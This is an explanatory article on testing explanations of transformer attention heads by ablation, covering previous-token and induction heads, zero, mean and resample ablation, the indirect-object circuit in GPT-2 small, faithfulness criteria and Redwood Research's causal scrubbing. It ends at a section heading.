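# Testing explanations of attention heads by ablation, and what such tests miss on unfamiliar inputs

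## Attention heads, and what it means to ablate one

An attention head is a unit of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. At each position in a text, a head moves information from selected earlier positions into the current one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, often summarize a head in a short phrase, such as "copies the previous token" or "repeats a sequence from earlier in the text."

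Researchers usually check such a phrase by ablation. They replace the head's output with another value, run the model again and measure how much worse its predictions become. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues compare this to a knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads for that paper.

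If ablating a head makes the predictions much worse, the head mattered on the texts in the test. This does not show that the short phrase describing the head is correct, or how the head behaves on other kinds of text. These limits matter because one purpose of explaining a model's parts is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has tested. They are easy to find even for the previous-token head, which has about the simplest job that researchers have attributed to any head.

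### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed by hand in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is 0 nats if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and about 0.693 nats if it splits the probability evenly between the right token and one other.

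The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers, each made of several heads working in parallel, move information between positions. Most transformers alternate them with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Each head in a layer adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer. Later layers, however, read from the altered total.

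A head uses only a small part of this channel. Its vectors often have 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can therefore write into separate subspaces and never interact, and a later head can read one earlier head's output but not another's.

### What a head computes

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. To find out where to read from at position $i$, the head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query, and multiplies the stream at each position up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$, which gives the keys. The dot product of the query with a key is the score for that position. A softmax over the scores yields attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then takes a value from each position, using a third matrix $W_V$, averages the values according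 to the weights, and converts the average with an output matrix $W_O$ into a vector that it adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the division keeps the scores in a convenient range. Suppose the text is "the cat sat" and the head's scores at "sat" are 0 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 0 for "sat". The weights are then about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, so the head's output at "sat" is almost entirely a transformed version of the stream at "cat".

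The four matrices form two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, which determine where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the OV circuit, which affects only what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Because the two circuits are separate, a single head in a one-layer model that attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The OV circuit receives only "keep", so it boosts both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came just before. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

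### The previous-token head and the induction head

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one and copies information from it. Olsson and colleagues measure this attention by averaging, over an example text, the weight that each position gives to the token before it. A perfect head would score 1, but real heads also attend to other tokens. The previous-token head in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, for example, also put some weight on the current token and the token two places back.

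The main known use of such a head is to supply another one, the induction head. After a repeated token A, an induction head attends to the token that followed A earlier and predicts it again. Take a text that mentions "Marie Curie", goes on for a while and then reaches "Marie" once more, and assume that each name is a single token. The model gets to "Curie" like this:

1. At the first "Curie", the previous-token head attends one place back and writes into the stream a record that the preceding token was "Marie".
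2. At the second "Marie", the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from "Marie". Its keys draw on the records that the previous-token head has left, so the key at "Curie" matches.
3. The induction head attends to "Curie", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Curie" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the link in the second step K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. One layer of ordinary attention is not enough for induction, because its attention score depends on the attending token and the attended token, while induction requires information about the token before the attended one. Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by altering the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise gain little from a long context, became markedly better at using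 it.

"This head copies the previous token" contains three claims. The first is about where the head attends. It concerns the QK circuit, and anyone can check it by looking at attention weights. The second is about what the head writes, which concerns the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head with nothing to match often attends strongly to a default token whose value vector is small, so it writes very little. The third claim, which may only be implied, is about which later components use the copy.

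A vector in the residual stream does nothing until a later component, or the final step that produces the logits, reads it. The record "preceded by Marie" need not make "Marie" or any other word more likely at that spot. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported that, in two-layer models he and others there had trained, the previous-token head's OV circuit copies the token into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK circuit copies it back into the usual one for comparison. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would see a head attending to the previous token and miss its role, as Elhage and colleagues warn.

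They later had to revise their own account of which heads use which others. They found a bug in the software behind one diagram, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Two kinds of definition

Researchers can define a type of attention head by what it does or by how it works. A behavioural definition relies on observable patterns. For example, a previous-token head is any head that gives most of its attention to the preceding token on some sample of text. A mechanistic definition of the same head would describe how its QK circuit picks out the preceding position, what its OV circuit extracts, and where the result goes. Behavioural definitions are much easier to apply, since a researcher only has to run the model and compute a score, but two heads with the same score can find the preceding position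 in different ways. A correct mechanistic definition is more useful once found, because it supports predictions about new inputs and about what will happen when a part changes.

Induction heads have been defined both by mechanism and by behaviour, and Alexandre Variengien argues in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that readers confuse the two definitions. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism, the two-head arrangement above, in a toy model. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study much larger models, whose weights are harder to analyse, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and it must raise that token's logit. People cite the two papers together and come away believing that someone has worked out the mechanism of induction in large models.

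Variengien also objects that the two-head mechanism is only the minimal way to build an induction head. Other induction heads match longer prefixes, and even in the toy model, many more paths contribute than the one in the standard account. He does not know whether that account is mostly right with details missing or covers only a small part of the mechanism. He also thinks that a score on random tokens is weak evidence of a head's general behaviour. Random tokens lack the grammar, topic and other cues of ordinary text, and he suspects that some heads with complicated functions fall back on induction without them. A mechanistic induction head will pass the behavioural test, but other heads may pass it too.

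The same caution applies to the previous-token head. A high average weight on the preceding token establishes the head's attention pattern on the sampled text, but it doesn't support any claim beyond that pattern.

### The ablation effect

Ablation goes beyond observing a head by replacing its output. The ablation effect is the loss with the replacement minus the loss without it, averaged over a set of $N$ test inputs.

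$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[L_{\text{replaced}}(x_n) - L_{\text{intact}}(x_n)\Big]$$

Li and Janson (2024) write the quantity in the same form in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, but they score the altered model against the intact model's predictions, while many others score it against the true next token. Accuracy or another measure can replace loss. Testing each head separately takes one evaluation per head. BERT, an early Google language model, required 144, according to the overview *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

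The formula leaves open what to put in the head's place. Three choices are common:

- Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the head's average output over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the head produced on a different input. In practice this can be very simple. For *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), the researchers took inputs in batches of 25 and shifted the activations along by one, so that each input received its neighbour's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list resample ablation among several names for activation patching, the general practice of overwriting a model's internal values with values from another run.

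Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different effects for the same head on the same input. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one has a logit of 3 and the other a logit of 1. The correct token then has a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.127 nats. Suppose also that the head writes directly to the logits and contributes 2 of the correct token's 3. Zero ablation leaves both logits at 1, so each token has a probability of 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.693 nats, an effect of 0.566. If the head's average contribution to the correct token's logit across the reference set is 0.5, mean ablation leaves logits of 1.5 and 1. The loss is then 0.474 nats, an effect of 0.347.

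Suppose the head contributes 2 on a quarter of inputs and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.5. On an input where the head contributes 2, resample ablation keeps that contribution one time in four, when the random draw also gives 2, and removes it otherwise.

| Replacement | Head's contribution to the correct logit | Loss (nats) | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.127 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0.693 | 0.566 |
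| Mean | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.347 |
| Resample | 2 in a quarter of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.552 on average | 0.425 |

The model, the head and the input are the same in every row. Zero and mean ablation give different results because they remove different parts of the head's output. The appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits that output into a constant part, its average over prompts, and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Researchers also disagree about whether either number fairly measures the head's contribution.

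Averaging over inputs also hides how the effect varies between them. In this example, the head contributes nothing on three quarters of the inputs, so zero ablation changes nothing there, and the average effect over the whole set falls to 0.142 nats. A head that helped slightly on every input could produce the same average. The ablation effect always depends on both the head and the set of inputs. The population the inputs are drawn from is called the test distribution, and changing it can make the same head look indispensable or idle.

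Researchers also have to decide whether removing a head may change where later heads attend. In a full ablation it may, because every later component reads the altered stream. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and record all its attention weights, then remove the head in a second run while forcing the other heads to use the recorded weights. Removing the head can then change only the values that later heads carry. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from the two procedures. The difference could be large for a previous-token head, though, because it helps an induction head by changing that head's keys, which help determine where it attends. A pattern-preserving ablation keeps the induction head's attention weights fixed, so a small effect would not be evidence against the induction explanation.

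### Testing the description instead of the head

All of these procedures test a head's importance by removing it. An effect of 0.566 nats is consistent with the description "copies the previous token", but it is equally consistent with any other description on which the head does something useful for these inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* switches off a group of heads completely and treats a large drop only as evidence that the group is necessary.

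To test the description, a researcher has to remove something else. In an explanation-preserving ablation, the parts of the computation that matter according to the explanation stay, and the researcher replaces the rest. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly move. Scherlis and his colleagues at Redwood did this for the attention claim about their previous-token heads. They discarded the weights that the QK circuit had computed and substituted an idealised pattern, in which every position attends to its predecessor and to nothing else. They then compared the damage with the damage from ablating the head altogether:

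$$\text{fraction recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{idealised}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The idealised pattern recovered 99% of the difference. If ablating the head raised the loss by 0.5 nats, replacing its real attention with the idealised pattern would raise it by only 0.005. For the induction heads in the same models, a simple rule recovered less, about 65%. Under this rule, the head attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. Roughly a quarter of what those heads contributed still depended on attention that the rule did not capture, even though "induction head" was an accurate name for them.

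The 99% is strong evidence about where the head attends, but only in two-layer models without MLP layers and on the text that Redwood used. The OV circuit ran as normal, so the substitution could not test what the head writes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turned the idea into a general procedure. A hypothesis about how a model works determines which internal values a researcher may swap for values from other inputs, and the researcher then tests whether the behaviour persists after the swaps. Such a hypothesis can cover where a head attends, what it writes, and which components use what it writes.

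### Two things people call "out of distribution"

Discussions of ablation often use the phrase "out of distribution", which has two largely unrelated meanings.

An out-of-distribution input is text of a kind that the test distribution never or almost never produces. The model runs on it normally, without any intervention. An explanation that fits familiar text may not fit such inputs. For a researcher who has tested a head on ordinary English prose, repeated strings of random tokens are an extreme case. Elhage and colleagues call such strings "totally off distribution" and found that their induction heads still worked on them. They took this as strong support for the hypothesis, because statistics about which word tends to follow which could not have helped.

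An off-distribution activation is an internal value that the model never produces in normal running. Ablation can create one even when the input text is ordinary. Zero ablation is the usual cause, because a head may never output anything close to a zero vector, and later components then receive a sum unlike any they received in training. As *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, zeroing a head that is irrelevant to the task can therefore disrupt later components that are relevant to it. Part of the measured drop in performance then comes from the replacement value itself.

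Mean ablation reduces this risk without removing it. The head in the example above contributes either 2 or nothing, so its mean is 0.5, a value it never produces. Resample ablation avoids this problem by inserting only values that the head produced on some input, but an inserted value may not fit the rest of the current text. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, where the replacement removes information that the model needed, from what they call spoofing, where the replacement inserts false information. If the first "Curie" receives the output that a previous-token head produced in another text, the residual stream there may then record that the preceding token was "the". In that case, the induction head finds no match at "Curie" when "Marie" appears again. If "the" appears instead, the induction head finds a false match and raises the probability of "Curie".

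## First view: a drop in performance on a task shows what a head does there

On the first view, the ablation effect is direct evidence of what a head does. If removing a head makes a model worse at a task, the head was contributing to that task, whatever its attention pattern looks like.

The older way to explain a head was to look at where it attends. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review that defends ablation, cites two studies that found problems with this method. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could give identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the tokens with the highest weights and often saw little change, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined the output. Attention weights can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. A researcher who ablates a head changes the model and observes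 the result, so the review treats ablation as causal evidence and attention patterns as a source of hypotheses.

A head's attention pattern doesn't always show whether a model depends on that head. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) followed several types of head through the training of several language models and compared the effect of removing them with that of removing random heads. At one point in training, the previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them did no more harm than removing random heads. Heads that attend to the first token showed the reverse in two models. The models' predictions depended on these heads about 2 billion training tokens before the heads' attention pattern formed.

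Defenders of this view also hold that a test only has to cover the inputs the claim is about. A researcher can support the claim "this head helps GPT-2 choose the right name in sentences of this form" without testing the head on poetry or computer code. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defend such narrow work by comparing it to research on model organisms in biology, where detailed knowledge of one species has helped to explain others.

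### From pruning heads to explaining them

Researchers first ablated heads to find out how many they could remove without much loss in a model's performance. According to the review, Michel and colleagues (2019) zeroed BERT's heads one at a time on several tasks and found that most made little difference. Voita and colleagues (2019) pruned about four fifths of the 48 heads they studied in a translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Neither result required knowing what a head computed, because making a model smaller only requires knowing which heads can be removed.

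Olsson and colleagues tested how ablating heads affects in-context learning, a language model's tendency to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because it has more context to draw on. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which was roughly 0.4 nats in trained models of many sizes. In small models without MLP layers, they used ablation to trace almost all of this difference to induction heads. They call the ablations "by far our strongest evidence" for the models they ablated.

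Oddly, removing most of the other heads in the same experiments *increased* in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these ablations damaged ordinary prediction and so left more tokens for which context could help. The model became worse overall, but the difference in performance between early and late tokens grew. A head's apparent role in an ablation test therefore depends on the score used as well as on the head.

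"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" limits its conclusion to what the evidence supports. It accepts induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but regards the ablations as only suggestive for small models with MLP layers. It includes no ablations of its full-scale models.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used ablation to explain a complete behaviour. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences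 and preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

They concluded that 26 heads do most of the work. Such a set of components and connections, said to carry out a behaviour, is called a circuit. In the example sentence, its main steps are as follows:

1. At "went", previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", induction heads attend to "went", and duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Both write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
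3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) read this signal from the second "John". They alter the queries of the next group so that it attends less to "John".
4. Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced a head's output with the output it gave on a sentence with different names, but only along chosen paths through the model, and measured the change in logit difference. They used the drop to locate a head and further tests to describe what it did. To test the name movers, they multiplied the residual stream at each name by the head's OV matrix and checked whether the name was among the top five resulting tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

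Step 2 is the best argument for studying heads task by task. On the standard account, an induction head would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help with this task. Wang and colleagues found that its output in this task points to the position of the first "John". When they changed the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect. Someone who knew only the label "induction head" would have missed this use, and so would have missed why the previous-token heads matter for the task.

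"Interpretability in the Wild" does not establish every step of its explanation equally well. For lack of time, it omits weight-level checks of the induction and duplicate-token heads, and it leaves every MLP layer intact throughout. GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all MLP layers after the first are removed, so the 26 heads explain how the model does the task only with the MLP layers in place.

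### Mean ablation over matched sentences

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by removing everything else, which required choosing what to put in its place. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, with the mean taken over a matched set of sentences with three different names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, David gave a drink to".

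The three-name sentences have the same grammar as the originals but no repeated name, so they have no single right answer. Every original sentence repeats a name, so the mean output of a duplicate-token head over those sentences would still signal a repetition. Averaging over the three-name sentences removes that clue. Wang and colleagues also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. A head ablated this way still supplies what all sentences of that template have in common, but no information about which name occurred twice.

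The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small picks one name over the other, but not how it predicts that a name should come next, because the ablated heads may still supply that information.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit. Here $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the heads in circuit $C$ run normally and all other heads are mean-ablated, and $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the full model.

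Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small.}$$

The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate groups of heads, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds one group gets perfect faithfulness and never learns of the other. Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

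$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small.}$$

In the example, let $K$ be the whole group that the researcher found. Removing $K$ leaves the circuit with no heads, so it fails, while the model still performs the task using the other group. This large difference shows that the circuit was incomplete.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. The circuit failed its hardest completeness test, a greedy search for the worst subsets, which found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and they usually could not be interpreted.

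Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be doing something. For each head $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

The set $K$ is needed because a head's contribution may be visible only after its substitutes are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Every head in the circuit passed the test, but some passed narrowly, with an effect of around 1% of the original logit difference.

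They also tested a smaller circuit without the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit, or the backup heads. On the faithfulness test, it differed from the full model by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was less complete, so a researcher who used faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

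### Head ablation in recent work

The 2026 review calls head ablation the strongest method available for validating mechanistic explanations. Its reasoning resembles the faithfulness and minimality tests. If an explanation is right, removing the parts it treats as important should lower performance a lot, and removing the rest should lower it little. The review's best evidence comes from work it attributes to Basile and colleagues (2025), in which removing heads associated with countries made a model worse at geography questions but not at other categories. A general disruption of the model would have lowered all the scores.

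The review concedes that ablation mainly shows whether a component is necessary. It is more reliable on the argument than on individual results. For example, it describes head 9.9 of GPT-2 (layer 9, head 9) as suppressing the right answer, but Wang and colleagues found that the head copies the right name to the output.

*Thinking Sparks!* shows that a drop can be hard to interpret in a more capable model. The study looked for heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length, then zeroed about 5 to 10 of them and reran the benchmarks. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. On the 2025 AIME, it fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. The study calls such differences strong causal evidence that the heads are a critical part of the reasoning circuit. But in a 7-billion-parameter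 model, zeroing the corresponding heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Results from the comparison groups are even harder to explain on a simple reading. The smaller model's scores on all four reasoning benchmarks fell to zero when the researchers zeroed heads from its circuit for trivia questions. If the size of a drop on a mathematics test showed that heads do mathematical reasoning, these trivia heads would be the strongest candidates. More probably, the model needs them for almost everything.

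Xu guards against part of this problem with a control group. His method first clusters heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs, without specifying a function in advance. It then zeroes a proposed group and compares the effect with that of zeroing five random groups of the same size. A group passes if zeroing it raises the loss, lowers both the accuracy and the logit of the right token, and changes at least one of these clearly more than zeroing the random groups does.

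In OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the method selected five heads in the first layer. Removing them raised the loss on a test of repeated sequences by 1.85 nats, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups of heads from that layer. The logit of the correct token fell from 2.56 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the five heads matter more than others in the layer, but weak evidence about how a model completes repeated sequences, because OLMo 1B could hardly complete them even before the ablation. Its accuracy was then 1%, and its loss was 9.47 nats, not far below the 10.8 nats it would get by assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens.

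Xu's negative result is more persuasive. In OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, a refined version of the clustering found a group of heads that stood out statistically from random partitions of the data. Removing the group improved the loss, so although the heads behaved alike, the model did not depend on them for its predictions. Without the ablation, Xu would have had no reason to reject the group.

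### When the higher-scoring circuit is the worse one

The evidence so far concerns whether an ablation score is informative outside the task, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, question whether it can be trusted on the task itself. They asked whether faithfulness can rank one circuit above another of equal size even when the second reproduces the model's behaviour better.

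They took published circuits for four language-model tasks, including indirect object identification, and swapped some of each circuit's parts for parts outside it. This gave up to 180 variants per task, all the same size as the original. For each variant they computed two numbers. The faithfulness score compared the full output probabilities of circuit and model on 100 prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

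$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

On most tasks, the behaviour score $Q(S)$ was the share of 100 other prompts on which circuit $S$ gave the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues always computed $Q$ with resample ablation outside the circuit, but computed $F$ with resample, mean and zero ablation in turn. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher $F$ had the lower $Q$.

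| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Misranked pairs, of 50,535 | Median loss in behaviour score | Misranked pairs that lose 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 2,879 (5.7%) | 1.0 point | 333 |
| Mean | 7,824 (15.5%) | 3.0 points | 2,968 |
| Zero | 16,234 (32.1%) | 14.1 points | 10,607 |

Faithfulness was less accurate at ranking circuits that researchers might have to choose between. Geng and colleagues ran four automated circuit-finding methods on the same four tasks and, for each method, compared the circuits it found in pairs. Even under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method.

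Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs of the heads it is supposed to leave alone. An induction head inside a circuit still computes normally, but if the circuit omits one of the heads that feed it, it computes on a replacement value. Two circuits may react differently to such values, and the one they disrupt less gets the higher score. To test this, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of restored signals that reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The result shows that replacement values can cause a misranking. Because the search could try up to 50 sets per pair, the result does not show that restoring signals at random usually repairs one.

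Defenders of task-based ablation can answer part of this well. Geng and colleagues judge which circuit is "better" by $Q$, which is itself an ablation score. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without sharing its mechanism, so a misranking is a disagreement between two measures of behaviour. We should expect some disagreement, because one measure uses whole probability distributions and the other uses only the top answer. Most of the losses under resample ablation are also tiny. With 100 test prompts and three replacement inputs for each, the median loss of one point is 3 answers in 300 on a task with one answer per prompt.

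The reply is much weaker for zero ablation, where nearly two thirds of the misranked pairs lose at least five points. It also gives little support to the mean ablation used in the original study. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs, with an average loss of 6.6 points, while resample ablation misranked 4.4%. A faithfulness score is therefore reasonable evidence that a circuit is much better than a poor one, but it can't show which of two circuits of similar quality is better. A score from zero ablation may not be reasonable evidence even of a large difference.

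### The model's mistakes

A circuit may also match the model on average because the model is usually right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They split the prompts by whether the full model answered correctly and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer in each set.

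GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other 84.8%, the circuit gave the correct name. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, although those methods aimed to match the model's output rather than the correct answer.

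The errors are so rare that an average almost completely hides the failure. The hand-built circuit agrees with GPT-2 small about 98.8% of the time when each type of prompt is weighted by how often it occurs. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree 99.1% of the time and reproduce none of GPT-2 small's errors.

Circuits may reproduce fewer of a model's errors than its correct answers because the errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. Close calls don't explain the gap on the indirect-object task, where the hand-built circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the paired correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. The explanation is more plausible for multiple-choice science questions, where the pairing narrowed several of the gaps.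 On those questions, one circuit in Llama 3.1 reproduced 46.7% of the paired correct answers and 54.9% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads that would help the indirect-object circuit reproduce the model's errors if restored at particular positions, and settled on 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

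Many of the additions carried information about the object in the sentence. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The original circuit produces the correct name, while the extended one reproduces the model's error. The researchers took the 137 errors that the extension had reproduced and replaced the information from the object position with what the word "snack" would have supplied. In 107 of these cases, the extended circuit then produced the correct name.

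Defenders of the original circuit can point out that its heads are involved in the errors too. When Zhang and colleagues took only the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads and fed it to the original circuit's name movers, the circuit made the same mistake as the model in 120 of the 137 cases. The description of how those heads pass information along held up, but the circuit lacked some of their inputs. Defenders can add that Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, and that fewer than 1% of the prompts are exceptions.

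On harder tasks, errors are too common to dismiss as rare. When a small model completed the documentation of Python functions, 35% of its answers were wrong. Under mean ablation, the hand-built circuit for this task reproduced 35.8% of these errors, against 77.1% of the correct answers. Restricting the claim to prompts that the model gets right doesn't help much, because a researcher who wants to predict the model's answer doesn't yet know whether it will be correct. The templates also fill in the object at random, and the circuit doesn't explain why a bone should lead to a different name than a snack.

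## Second view: an explanation must survive replacing everything it calls irrelevant

On the second view, you test an explanation by randomizing everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ordinary ablations are generally good for showing which components matter, but not what information each one processes.

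The same researchers developed causal scrubbing, a general form of explanation-preserving ablation, at Redwood Research in 2022 to test both kinds of claim together. The explanation has to account for a single number, the expected value of a score $f$ on a stated set of inputs $D$, and it covers only those inputs. The score is usually the loss, but it can be any quantity computed from the model's output.

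### The procedure

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher first has to write the explanation in a precise form with three parts:

- A graph $G$ of the model's own computation, divided into whatever pieces are convenient. It must give exactly the same result as the model on every input in $D$.
- A simpler graph $I$, the interpretation, in which each node computes something a person can understand, such as "the previous token".
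- A mapping that pairs each node of $I$ with a node of $G$. Any part of $G$ without a partner is irrelevant according to the explanation.

Redwood illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A detects whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D detects whether at least one of them is. The explanation calls another part, C, irrelevant, although C feeds into D. If the explanation is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher can also replace C's activation with the one it has on any other input.

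Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, all in the same run:

1. Draw a reference input at random from $D$ and start at the output of the model.
2. Look at the parts that feed directly into the current one. For each part that matters according to the explanation, draw a random input that agrees with the reference input on the corresponding node of $I$.
3. For the parts that don't matter, draw one random input without any restriction and use their activations on it.
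4. Move back to each part that matters, treat its newly drawn input as the reference, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's input is reached.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and record the score.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the scores.

If the explanation is right, this average should equal the model's ordinary average. The test is demanding because errors in different parts of the explanation can all worsen the model's output in the same run. When Redwood tested an explanation of how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

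Redwood calls an activation "irrelevant" if it carries no information relevant to the behaviour, not if the model would work equally well without it. It tests this by resampling, which replaces the activation with one from another input, because zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and has learned to use a backup whenever a certain part outputs zero. Zeroing that part triggers the backup, so the part seems irrelevant even though the model normally depends on it. An activation from another input is a normal output for that part, so it doesn't trigger the backup, and the loss rises.

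### The percentage of loss recovered

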